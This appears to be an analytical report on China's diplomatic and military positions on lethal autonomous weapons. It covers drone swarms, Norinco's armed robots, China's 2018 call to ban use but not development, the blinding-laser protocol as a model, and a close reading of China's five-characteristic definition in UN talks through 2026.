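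The Communist Party has its own reasons to limit delegation. In a PLA unit, a Party committee oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, an officer who represents the Party. In *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, Wirth (2025) finds that PLA doctrine prescribes mission command, but that Xi Jinping's concentration of power and insistence on Party discipline run counter to it. Yet China's leaders have long worried that rigid, over-centralised command weakens their forces, according to Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025).

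Shi and Zhao's proposal offers a way to reconcile the two aims by keeping campaigns under the leadership's control and letting small units decide on strikes. It is uncertain whether the Party would accept this. By early 2026, investigations and dismissals had removed five of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Lim argues that the purges and the turn to AI both stem from Xi's distrust of his commanders, and that Xi hopes machines can make up for their shortcomings. The newspaper articles cannot confirm this interpretation of Xi's motives.

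If Lim is right, a swarm might appeal to the leadership because, while an officer may use their own judgement, a swarm's software stays within the limits headquarters sets. But the Party cannot reach a swarm that has lost contact, whereas a commissar could pass an order from Beijing to an officer by any channel that still worked.

Wanting central control gives the Party a reason to insist on tight limits before launch and a reliable way to recall the drones. It does not necessarily give the Party a reason to have a person examine each target, since a headquarters in Beijing could approve a whole class of targets and still keep complete political control of the operation.

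### Ground robots that wait for permission

The most explicit Chinese description of a human approval step concerns ground robots. China North Industries Group Corporation (Norinco), the country's biggest maker of land weapons, sells four-legged "robotic wolves" that can carry rifles, grenade launchers and small missiles. Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), an article from the state-run China Daily, draws on an interview with Zeng Kan, the project manager. It reports that after locking on to a target, the robots send information to human controllers and "wait for firing permission", which puts a human in the loop.

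The South China Morning Post also reported the requirement. eWeek quotes its report that the robots could identify and target autonomously, but that the system "still required human confirmation before a strike". eWeek attributes the claim to the military, whereas China Daily's version comes from an article about Norinco's product. Norinco is promoting the robots abroad and may want to reassure buyers. The PLA uses such robots in street-fighting exercises, and its versions could have different settings.

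Chinese state media do not always mention the approval step, even for these robots. CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026), a short text from the state broadcaster's international channel, credits them with "precise strikes" and leaves out the controllers. Voice of China's *中国机器狼又进化了！“狼窝”内部画面公开* (2026), a state radio item from 5 December in which a Norinco expert describes the sensors and weapons of the latest version, also leaves out the controllers.

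These omissions show that journalists can leave out an approval step that a weapon reportedly has, so when they don't mention one for a swarm, that is weak evidence that the swarm lacks it. CCTV's accounts of Atlas and of the test with more than 200 drones did not mention human confirmation. Neither does the passage on the two swarms in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations*, although the article mentions confirmation for the ground robots.

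The robots' requirement is also weak evidence that the swarms have one. CETC and NUDT developed the swarms, not Norinco. A ground robot can wait behind a wall while its controller studies the image, and its batteries last at least two hours, whereas a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying. The robots' controller also has less to supervise. At the previous Zhuhai air show, Norinco demonstrated a leader, a shooter and a support robot together, so only one armed robot needed close supervision, while an operator of 96 drones may face dozens of requests at once.

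Even with one robot, how well the controller can judge what to approve depends on their situation. eWeek reports that soldiers can direct the pack by voice, from a console, with a special glove or through controls mounted on their rifles. A soldier aiming a rifle in a street fight may not have time to notice, as someone at a console might, that the figure in the image is carrying a child.

If the robots work as China Daily describes, a robot that loses contact before receiving permission should not fire. The article does not specify whether permission covers one shot, one person or everyone in a room, or whether a soldier can turn off the permission requirement.

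## The call to ban use but not development

In April 2018, China called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it told campaigners that it did not support a ban on developing or producing them. A country that joined such a ban could still design, test and stockpile these weapons. In its own papers, China treats development as a source of danger, but the treaties it has proposed would leave development legal.

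### From the 2016 paper to the statement of 13 April 2018

China's *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) supported a "legally binding protocol" on the use of LAWS, similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. China doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and stated that they could not make proportionate decisions, which weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. It also argued that national reviews of new weapons could not solve the problem, because the reviews differ from state to state and their findings are not binding.

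The same paper warns that "the development and use of LAWS" will lower the threshold and cost of war, making wars easier to start and more frequent. Yet the protocol that China supported covered only use, not development, and the paper asks states only for caution in using the weapons until a solution is found.

In its next paper, in April 2018, China no longer supported a protocol. It asked instead for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" (quoted in Kania, 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). It warned against any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology" and described LAWS narrowly, by five characteristics that it used again in 2022.

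China submitted the paper for a GGE meeting that ran from 9 to 13 April. On the last morning, its delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". China had left a treaty out of the paper days earlier, and it did not publicly explain the change. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* treats China as having supported a binding instrument all along, whereas Kania sees a real gap in the April paper. The meeting's agenda does not explain the omission, because options for dealing with the weapons were one of its three topics.

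The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a treaty, asked China's delegation how far the ban would go. In a statement the same day, the campaign reported China's answer that its call was "limited to use only" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). Wareham (2018) writes in *Report on Activities*, the campaign's longer account of the meeting, that China supported banning use "but not development or production". Both accounts are second-hand, but China's own announcement also mentioned only use, and the campaign had no obvious reason to understate a new supporter's commitment.

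The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018) lists China among 26 states calling for a ban, with an asterisk indicating that China supports a ban on use only. The total therefore includes at least one state that wanted much less than the campaign did. Wareham reports that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiations on new law, which left China as the only permanent member of the UN Security Council calling for a ban.

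### The swarm contest announced the same day

Also on 13 April, as Kania pointed out, the Chinese air force published details of an upcoming contest for fully autonomous drone swarms to evaluate progress and explore new concepts for swarm combat. Kania concluded that China's apparent commitment to limit the use of autonomous weapons was unlikely to stop it from building its own.

The two announcements are compatible, since the proposed ban would permit development, including contests. The shared date may be a coincidence, and Kania does not say that the contest's drones carried weapons. The content is more telling than the date, because the air force was pursuing full autonomy in swarms for combat while diplomats were proposing to ban some uses of full autonomy.

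Kania describes the policy as "strategic ambiguity", meaning that China keeps its position vague to avoid committing itself. She suggests that China may want to stay free to develop autonomous weapons while publicly siding with the states that want a ban. The resulting pressure would fall mostly on the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion. She connects this to the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", which uses law to restrict an opponent.

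She also compares the April paper with a 2011 PLA dictionary, which defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This definition covers far more weapons than the diplomats' description of LAWS, so the PLA could classify a weapon as an "AI weapon" even if the Foreign Ministry would not consider it a LAWS.

Kania offers the motive as a possibility, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. The same documents are consistent with a government that sincerely wants to keep fully autonomous weapons out of war but doesn't trust its rivals to do the same. Kania also thought the PLA was unlikely to use such weapons, because the technology was unreliable and its commanders value central control. If she was right, China was proposing to ban something it had little wish to do.

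China gave the campaign a clear answer when asked about its position on development. The phrase "fully autonomous" was vague, however, and the value of a promise not to use such weapons depends on which weapons the phrase covers.

### What a ban on use permits

If a treaty banned only the use of autonomous weapons, a government's engineers could still write software that lets drones find and attack vehicles without human approval, and test it on old trucks at a range. A factory could build 10,000 of these drones, and the army could store them near a border and train crews to launch them. The government would break the treaty only when it sent the drones against an enemy. Such a treaty would have permitted CETC's strike on a command vehicle at a range in March 2026, even if the Atlas system had met every part of the definition.

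A ban on using a weapon does not cover selling it, so a treaty has to forbid sales separately. Otherwise, a company could sell the drones to a state that never joined the treaty, and that state could use them without breaking the treaty.

The table compares China's call with the blinding-laser protocol and with the ban that the campaign demanded in its statement of 13 April 2018.

| Activity | China's call, 2018 | Blinding-laser protocol | The campaign's demand |
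|---|---|---|---|
| Development and testing | Permitted | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Production | Permitted | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Stockpiling | Permitted | Permitted | Not stated |
| Sale or gift to others | Not stated | Prohibited | Not stated |
| Use in war | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

These activities are harder to separate for software than for hardware. An army might own thousands of drones that need a person to approve each attack, and a software update might remove that requirement overnight. Before the update, the drones would be legal even under a treaty that banned stockpiling fully autonomous weapons. A ban on production and stockpiling would therefore restrain such an army less than it appears to, unless the ban also covered weapons that are easy to convert.

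### The blinding-laser protocol as a model

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" with the combat function of causing "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Parties also "shall not transfer such weapons to any State or non-State entity". These are the protocol's only two prohibitions, and SIPRI likewise describes it as prohibiting use and transfer. It does not forbid states to develop, produce or store blinding lasers.

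The remaining articles allow other military lasers. Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training their forces, to avoid permanently blinding people with them. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of a legitimate use, such as aiming a laser at optical equipment. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, with visual acuity below 20/200 in both eyes.

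China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) returned to this model. Paragraph 12 suggests that states could follow the protocol's example and work towards an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", meaning those with all five characteristics. Unlike the 2018 call, this phrase does not mention "use", so on its own it could also cover development. A ban on use alone is the more likely meaning, because China chose a model that does not restrict development and did not ask to go beyond it.

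If China's proposed treaty copied Article 1 in full, it would also ban exports of the prohibited weapons. China's 2018 call did not mention exports. Its 2016 and 2022 papers do not specify whether a treaty "similar to" the protocol, or one following its "example", would include the sentence on transfers.

The model also suits lasers better than drones. The protocol applies to weapons "specifically designed" to blind, and a weapon's design can reveal that purpose. But the same drone may wait for approval before one attack and not before the next. Violations also leave different evidence. A doctor can measure the loss of sight that Article 4 describes, but a burnt-out truck doesn't show whether a person approved the strike.

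Armies could also give up blinding lasers without losing much, since they kept all their other military lasers. Autonomy is more valuable to them because it lets a swarm keep operating when jamming cuts off the operator. A state at war would therefore be more tempted to break a ban on using autonomous weapons than to break the laser protocol.

### The case for leaving development free

China's main objection to wide prohibitions is that autonomous weapons share technology with civilian products. In 2022 it argued that general prohibitions or restrictions might undermine countries' rights to use such technology peacefully. The GGE had addressed the same concern in 2017, concluding that its work should not hamper civilian research, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*. The concern is reasonable, because a program that recognises lorries can also count traffic, and one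 that divides a search among drones can help find lost hikers.

But a factory that connects recognition software to a warhead and removes the approval step is not doing civilian research. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots proposed defining the weapons by the functions of selecting and engaging targets. A treaty written that way could ban the finished weapon without restricting the traffic program. Shared technology is therefore a good reason to protect early research but a much weaker one to permit production.

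A ban on development would also be hard to verify, though China's papers of 2016 and 2022 don't give this as a reason for limiting a ban to use. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government can copy, hide or change software in minutes. Gerald Mako observes in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a post on the blog of the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, that checking compliance with existing or new rules depends mainly on states' assessments of their own weapons. If a treaty banned development without any means of inspection, dishonest governments might continue developing the weapons after honest ones had stopped.

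A ban on use would also be hard to verify. After a swarm destroys a column of trucks, the best evidence of whether anyone approved the strikes may be the attacker's own records, which the attacker can withhold or alter. Development can be easier to notice than use because it produces research papers, contests, tests and advertisements over several years. Outsiders know about Atlas because its makers wanted to show it. The difficulty of inspecting software could make either ban hard to enforce, so it does not clearly favour banning only use.

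A government may also want to develop the weapons because others are doing so. In 2022 China called for a balance between "legitimate defense development" and humanitarian concerns, and warned that general prohibitions might weaken countries' legitimate defence. Kania similarly suggested that all major armed forces may hesitate to limit development while their rivals seek an advantage. A country needs to understand autonomous swarms to defend itself against them, and building a few to practise against is a sensible way to learn.

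It does not need 10,000 for that purpose. A large stock could deter an enemy only if its owner might use it, and the treaty would forbid that unless it allowed a reply in kind. A state that builds a large stock under such a treaty is preparing for the treaty to fail, or at least looks to its neighbours as if it is, which gives them the same reason to build their own.

### The case against leaving development free

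Campaigners want a treaty to cover development and production as well as use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on ethical and moral concerns* (2018), delivered at the April meeting, described a requirement for meaningful human control as "the same thing" as a prohibition on all three. The two are not quite the same, because a state could keep every real attack under human control while owning weapons that can attack without it. Banning development therefore needs a separate justification, which depends on what governments are likely to do with such weapons once they have them.

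A stockpile of drones shortens the time between a decision to break the treaty and the first attack. A government that had to develop a swarm from scratch might need years, during which other states could notice and object, but one that already had the drones would only need to give an order. The pressure to give it would be greatest on an army that was losing because jamming had cut its drones off from their operators, and that knew the drones could attack without them. China accepted part of this reasoning in 2016 when it wrote that development, and not only use, would make wars more likely.

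The history of chemical weapons gives this argument mixed support. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but not their development, production or stockpiling. Britain and Germany held large stocks in the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Iraq, which was also a party, used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. States later banned development, production and stockpiling in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

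A ban on use alone can therefore hold between enemies who fear retaliation, even when both have the weapons, but it gives much less protection to a country that cannot retaliate in kind. It would probably be weaker still for autonomous drones because, while gas causes recognisable injuries, the victims of a swarm might never learn whether a person had approved the attack.

Production also helps the weapons spread. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution report, warned about the spread of such capabilities to non-state actors and urged the United States to monitor the trend. A ban on transfers like the one in the laser protocol would cover deliberate sales and gifts by the states that join. It would do less to prevent theft and copying, which become more likely as more drones circulate.

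### The American claim about Chinese exports in 2019

In November 2019 the US Defense Secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out lethal targeted strikes. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) reported the speech under a headline about China exporting "killer robots" to the Middle East, and went further than Esper by referring to drones that could kill with little or no human oversight. Breaking Defense (2019) noted that Esper had clearly stressed the word "advertised".

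The headline merged two claims by Esper. He said the Chinese government was exporting advanced military drones to the Middle East. He then said Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as autonomous, but in the quoted passage he did not name a drone or a buyer.

The exports to the Middle East are well documented. *Wings Along the BRI*, a London School of Economics report by Alden, Krol and colleagues, lists 272 Chinese armed drones by the country that received them. Five Middle Eastern countries received 188 of these: Saudi Arabia (70), Egypt (60), the United Arab Emirates (40), Iraq (12) and Jordan (6). But an armed drone may have a pilot on the ground who makes every decision, so the list is not evidence of autonomous weapons.

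It was not clear which drone Esper meant in his claim about autonomy, according to FlightGlobal's *DoD warns China exporting killer autonomous drones*. Media reports pointed to the Blowfish, a helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan, but differed on the model. FlightGlobal mentions the A2, while Defense One gives the A3 as an example and compares it to a helicopter with a machine gun.

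Ziyan advertised autonomy. Asia Times' *Is China exporting killer robots to Mideast* (2019) quotes the company as claiming that the A3 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions". Ziyan also announced that up to ten of its helicopters could autonomously form a swarm, according to UAS Vision's *China Negotiates Autonomous Gunships for Pakistan and Saudi Arabia*. Neither claim specifies who decides to shoot. Forming a swarm involves only flying, and a drone could perform a "combat mission" autonomously after a person had chosen its target. UAS Vision's headline also refers to negotiations with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, not completed sales.

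The evidence therefore supports Esper's careful wording but not the bolder headline. Ziyan advertised an armed drone as autonomous, but these reports do not show that any customer received one that could select and attack people without human approval.

If such a drone had been on sale, a treaty that banned only use would not have prevented a Chinese company from exporting it. A clause copied from the laser protocol would have prevented the export if the drone met the treaty's definition. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), a speech to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, describes China as having always been "prudent and responsible" in exporting arms. This is a general assurance, and the speech does not mention a rule on autonomous weapons.

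### What later Chinese texts say about development

Since 2021 China has asked countries to show restraint in developing military AI. A December 2021 position paper from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for more "self-restraint on AI research and development activities". Paragraph 15 of the 2022 working paper repeats the phrase almost word for word, so China had already made this request before it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. In October 2025 China's delegation told the disarmament committee that countries should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems.

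The call for restraint is a change of emphasis from April 2018, when China warned against impeding the development of AI, but it leaves development legal. The texts set no limit, identify no kind of project that countries should give up and provide for no verification. A government could cancel one swarm project, continue five others and still describe itself as restrained.

The 2022 paper also assumes that development will continue. In the same paragraph, China asks that the personnel who "develop and use such weapons systems" be trained and act ethically. This request follows the passage on acceptable weapons, for which the paper lets each country decide on specific measures. Restraint therefore applies to many more weapons than the proposed ban, but as a recommendation that each government interprets for itself. The October 2025 wording covers even more weapons, since an AI weapon system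 need not be autonomous.

China does not always include the request. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW a month after the speech, says that the development and application of military AI should help to maintain peace and comply with international law, but it does not mention restraint. Much of the paper concerns landmines and the general work of the CCW, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. Still, China evidently did not feel it had to repeat the call for restraint in the forum where it wants states to negotiate.

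China has become more cautious about the treaty. In 2018 it wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol. In the 2025 speech, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiations "when the conditions are mature" and said states should first seek consensus on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, found no new Chinese working papers or shift in rhetoric by early that year, and described China as resisting any broad ban that might limit development.

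In 2020 Human Rights Watch called China's preference for banning only use "unsurprising", since China was among the countries most advanced in pursuing such weapons. That explains why the position suits China, but it does not prove that China adopted it for that reason. China's later calls for restraint do not settle its motive either. They would be more convincing if China named a type of weapon it would not develop, or proposed treaty language against developing the weapons it calls unacceptable. It does neither in the texts from 2021 to 2025 discussed here.

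## How China defines the weapons it would prohibit

China would prohibit an autonomous weapon only if it has all five of these characteristics: it is lethal, acts without human intervention, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. China set out this definition in its August 2022 working paper for the GGE. The paper also defines a category of acceptable weapons that each country would regulate for itself, but many conceivable weapons fit neither category.

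### What the definition leaves aside

China wants the talks to focus on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". It argues that a broader discussion would raise more disagreements and make any result harder to reach. It also excludes autonomy that plays no part in the kill chain. For example, it says a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concerns, however autonomous it is.

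That example is hard to reconcile with a later paragraph, where China lists the links of the kill chain as observation, orientation, decision and action. Reconnaissance drones carry out the first of these. A scout that photographs a valley for a map is probably outside the kill chain. But a scout might also label a vehicle as a radar truck and pass its position to an armed drone. If the label is wrong, the unarmed scout may cause a lorry driver's death.

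China also asks the group to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between offensive and defensive weapons, and between weapons used against equipment and those used against people. It does not define these terms or attach a rule to any of them. The distinctions could later support exemptions, for instance for a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

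### The five characteristics

China defines lethality as a "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". A drone with an explosive charge normally meets this definition, while one that only jams a radar does not. The word "sufficient" leaves some room for argument, because a small charge meant to wreck an antenna can also kill the technician beside it.

China defines autonomy as the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". Because this covers the "entire process", a weapon is not autonomous under the definition if an operator approves the attack or corrects even one label halfway through the flight.

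Whether a weapon meets China's definition also depends heavily on when the task begins. An officer might mark a valley on a map, enter "radar truck" and launch a drone that does the rest by itself. If the task begins at launch, nobody has intervened in it, but if it includes the planning, the officer has. Since someone plans practically every attack, counting the planning would mean that hardly any weapon could be autonomous in China's sense.

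The third characteristic is that "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation". A drone with no radio receiver comes close to having this characteristic. A drone that accepts a stop command does not have it, and a manufacturer can add such a command without changing how the drone selects targets. A drone whose stop command is jammed is harder to classify. If jamming blocks the command for the 20 minutes in which the drone attacks, nobody can stop the attack, but the drone could be stopped before the jamming and can be stopped again afterwards. China does not specify whether a person must end the operation, so a manufacturer might argue that a timer is enough.

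China's criteria of autonomy and impossibility of termination overlap, because if nobody *can* intervene, nobody can stop the weapon. A weapon can be autonomous but still stoppable only if "absence" of human intervention means that nobody *did* intervene, as when an operator watches an attack and doesn't use a working stop button. An ordinary missile can be impossible to terminate without being autonomous, because a person chose its target but nobody can call it back.

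China defines a weapon as indiscriminate if it carries out its mission of killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A drone that attacks anything warm and moving, whether it is a soldier, a civilian or an animal, would qualify. A drone that targets radar trucks would probably not, even if it mistook one timber lorry in five for a radar truck, because it would still attack some objects and not others. International humanitarian law is stricter because it also treats a weapon as indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target. A weapon can therefore be too inaccurate to use lawfully without being indiscriminate in China's sense.

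Evolution means the weapon learns from its environment by itself and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". For example, a drone designed to attack vehicles might learn during a mission to attack the mechanics who repair them. A drone that only got better at recognising trucks would also be learning, but not beyond what its designers expected.

It is unclear whose expectations count, since the engineer may have foreseen behaviour that surprises the officer who launched the drone. China acknowledges part of the difficulty by encouraging "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution", but it proposes none. It does not ask for criteria for the other three characteristics, although "no way to terminate" needs them just as much.

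### One combination in 32

China suggests a treaty against weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Each characteristic is either present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations, and the treaty would cover only the one in which all five are present.

| Characteristics present | Number of combinations | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 5 | 0 |
| Two | 10 | 0 |
| Three | 10 | 0 |
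| Four | 5 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 1 |

The ban would cover only weapons that have all the characteristics, so removing any one would exempt a weapon. The share of weapons covered may not be one in 32, because the combinations are not equally common and some may be impossible. For example, if a weapon that nobody controls is by definition one that nobody can stop, eight of the 32 combinations cannot occur.

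The conditions for an acceptable weapon are also demanding. It may have a high degree of autonomy, but it must be "always under human control", and people must be able to suspend it "at any time". It must also be secure and reliable and comply with humanitarian law, including the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The table applies both sets of conditions to five hypothetical drones.

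| Invented drone | Characteristics | Category |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves every attack and can always call the drone back | Lethality | Acceptable, if it is reliable and complies with humanitarian law |
| It hunts radar trucks alone, accepts no stop command and does not learn | Lethality, autonomy, no termination | Neither |
| As above, but it attacks anything that moves | Lethality, autonomy, no termination, indiscriminate killing | Neither |
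| It attacks anything that moves and learns beyond expectations, but an operator can stop it | Lethality, autonomy, indiscriminate killing, evolution | Neither |
| As above, but nobody can stop it | All five | Unacceptable |

The second drone has three of the characteristics in China's definition. The proposed treaty would not ban it, because it attacks only one type of vehicle and its software stays the same. But it does not count as acceptable either, because no one can control or suspend it after launch. The third drone would kill everyone it found in the valley, but the treaty would not ban it because it does not learn.

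China wants to discuss only lethal weapons, which account for 16 of the 32 combinations. One of the 16 is unacceptable. Two are acceptable, one with evolution and one without, because an acceptable weapon cannot have the second, third or fourth characteristic. The remaining 13 fit neither category. That number rises to 14 if "reliable" also rules out a weapon that learns beyond expectations.

Counting this way still understates the gap between the two categories, because they are not exact opposites even on a single characteristic. An operator might control a drone for the first ten minutes of a task and leave it to act without human control for the next twenty. The drone lacks the second characteristic because human control was absent for only part of the task, but it isn't acceptable because it was not always under human control.

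China writes of classifying autonomous weapons into "two categories", unacceptable and acceptable, which suggests that every weapon should belong to one of them. Either way of achieving this conflicts with part of the text. If every weapon that lacks one of the five characteristics is acceptable, the conditions about human control and humanitarian law have no effect. If every weapon that fails those conditions is unacceptable, the ban is far wider than one on weapons with all five characteristics.

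The rolling text of the GGE on LAWS avoided this problem by prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the rest. Every drone therefore falls into one of the two categories, though states may argue for years about which one.

### "Not limited to" and "all of the five"

The conditions for the unacceptable category are ambiguous. Paragraph 11 of China's paper introduces the list of basic characteristics with the words "should include but not limited to the following", but paragraph 12 proposes the treaty for weapons with all five listed characteristics.

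"Not limited to" could mean that the five characteristics are examples. States could then add other grounds for calling a weapon unacceptable, such as an inability to recognise people who are surrendering, and a weapon might be unacceptable without having all five. The category would be wider than weapons with all five characteristics, but nobody could tell how much wider until states agreed on the additions.

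The same words can also narrow the category. If an unacceptable weapon must have the five characteristics and possibly others, each addition is one more condition to meet. With a sixth characteristic, there would be 64 possible combinations, and still only one, the combination with all six, would be in the category.

China cannot have meant that any one of the five characteristics is enough to make a weapon unacceptable. That reading would rule out 31 of the 32 possible combinations. Even a drone whose operator approves every attack would be unacceptable because it is lethal, yet China describes acceptable weapons that are plainly capable of killing.

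China probably regards a weapon with all five "basic characteristics" as the clear case and leaves other cases for later discussion. It writes that such weapons "clearly" have "anti-human characteristics", and its list seems to be a starting point. But it proposes a treaty only for weapons with all five. A Chinese diplomat could truthfully tell a state that wants a wide ban that the list is open, and tell a state that fears one that the proposed ban covers only weapons with all five.

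### Acceptable weapons and national rules

For acceptable weapons, China supports "tiered and categorized regulation", which presumably means stricter rules for riskier weapons, but it does not describe the tiers. Each country would choose its own measures and how to carry them out, taking into account its national situation and the conditions of modern combat. Countries could exchange experience through case studies and workshops, but the paper does not require them to report on their measures or meet a common minimum.

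Governments could therefore describe their weapons as acceptable whether they require an operator to approve every attack or require only a stop button. Read strictly, the condition that people can suspend a weapon "at any time" would exclude any drone that can attack after jamming has cut it off from its operator. But each government would judge for itself whether its weapons met the condition, so the condition may not set a common minimum.

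Russia takes a similar view of national discretion. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegation argued that states should decide on the "specific forms and methods" of human control, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia sees no convincing case for new prohibitions, whereas China supports at least one. But for a weapon that lacks even one of the five characteristics, both positions would leave most practical decisions to individual states.

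### The criticism that the ban is too narrow

In a March 2026 post for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako mainly objects that China would prohibit only weapons that meet all five criteria, a line he calls "remarkably narrow". He argues that this leaves considerable room for weapons with a human on the loop, who supervises attacks without approving each one. The text supports his argument, since an operator who can suspend a weapon at any time may satisfy China's conditions without choosing a target.

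Mako adds that weapons outside the ban could still break humanitarian law, for example by failing to tell civilians from combatants in cluttered surroundings. He also expects it to be harder to hold someone responsible when software performs most of the task and a human is only partly involved. He thinks the position suits China because the threshold leaves out many capabilities China is developing, though he names no specific Chinese weapon.

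Mako describes everything below the threshold as permitted if it has "appropriate" human involvement, but the 2022 paper does not use that word and requires that the weapon always be under human control. Taken literally, China's wording is stricter than Mako suggests and does not clearly permit drones that fit neither category. In practice he may still be right, because China proposes no international rule that would stop a government from using these drones.

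Another objection, which Mako does not make, is that a treaty against using only weapons with all five characteristics would add very little to existing law. Every such weapon kills indiscriminately, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats the GGE's draft rule against using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as a way of putting this existing prohibition into practice.

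Such a ban could still be useful. A government that reviews its own weapon may conclude that it is discriminate enough, and a treaty that names a type of weapon gives the government less discretion. A treaty could also ban sales, as the protocol on blinding lasers does. But limiting that discretion requires precise criteria, and a government determined to keep a weapon could dispute "exceeding human expectations" at least as easily as "indiscriminate".

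### The delegates' reply

Chinese delegates to the GGE dispute that the definition is narrow. They told interviewers that rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. The interviews, most probably from the 2023 study by Qiao-Franco and Bode, concerned the five characteristics as China had presented them in 2018.

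The delegates have a point about timing, because states can more easily give up a weapon that no army depends on yet, as they did with blinding lasers. Even if no weapon in today's arsenals fits a definition, one may in ten years.

The reply explains why the prohibited weapons might one day exist, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint about all the weapons that the definition leaves out. A weapon can also have "no human oversight" without having all five characteristics. The radar-truck drone in the table has no human oversight after launch, yet China's proposed treaty would not cover it. If American engineers built the weapon that the delegates feared, they could keep it outside the ban by locking its software before deployment so that it learned nothing new.

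China gives a better defence of the narrow definition in its working paper, arguing that broader talks are less likely to produce a result. Under a consensus rule, any major power could block a broad ban, so a narrow one that they all accept may be worth more. But Russia sees no case for any new prohibition, so it might block a narrow ban as well. The argument also depends on states widening the ban later, and China does not commit to that in its paper.

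### From the 2018 paper to the talks of 2026

China has hardly changed the five characteristics since 2018, but it has changed what they define. In April 2018 it used them to describe LAWS as a whole. Kania wrote in Lawfare that month that this characterised autonomous weapons "very narrowly, with many exclusions". Under that description, a drone that lacked any one of the five was not a LAWS, so it fell outside the talks.

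Since 2022, China has used the same list of characteristics to describe only the unacceptable category of LAWS. It added that this classification would not hamper further discussion of how to define LAWS. A drone with only three of the characteristics can now count as a LAWS, and states can discuss rules for it, but China's proposed ban still does not cover it.

Mako found that China's contributions through the 2025 GGE sessions kept the cumulative threshold unchanged. China's November 2025 working paper for the CCW's annual meeting neither repeated nor revised the five characteristics. It cited China's position papers on military AI and on AI ethics as examples of the country's contributions, but not the 2022 paper. Because the working paper introduced these examples with "such as", leaving out the 2022 paper is only weak evidence that China has lost interest in its definition.

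When the GGE discussed its draft description of LAWS on 2 March 2026, the Chinese delegate called the autonomous identification, selection and engagement of targets "core functions" and lethality an "intrinsic property", according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). She did not mention termination, indiscriminate killing or evolution. She wanted the description to exclude long-established conventional weapons, and warned against a definition so narrow that it created loopholes or one that blocked lawful technology.

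Her most important question was whether setting parameters in advance to select and engage targets was a form of human intervention. The draft stated that setting a target's parameters in advance would not exclude a weapon from the description of LAWS. The delegate called this wording vague and argued that if setting parameters was human intervention, such weapons should not count as LAWS. She proposed discussing the sentence further or deleting it.

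If other states had accepted that reasoning, entering "radar truck" before launch might have been enough to take the drone out of the category. Pakistan's delegate warned of this loophole, saying a state could claim its weapon merely acted on preloaded data. India usefully suggested that a weapon has little left to decide when people set parameters that amount to fixing a particular target, but has real autonomy when people supply only conditions and the weapon determines whether an object meets them.

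In September, the group settled on a distinction between a specific group of targets and a class of targets, which is close to India's. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also recorded that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so the test is what a weapon can do, not what its makers designed it to do. China's second characteristic instead refers to human intervention while the weapon carries out a task. A drone that can switch between attacking with and without human approval could therefore be a LAWS at all times under the group's description, but autonomous in China's sense only on missions where nobody intervenes.

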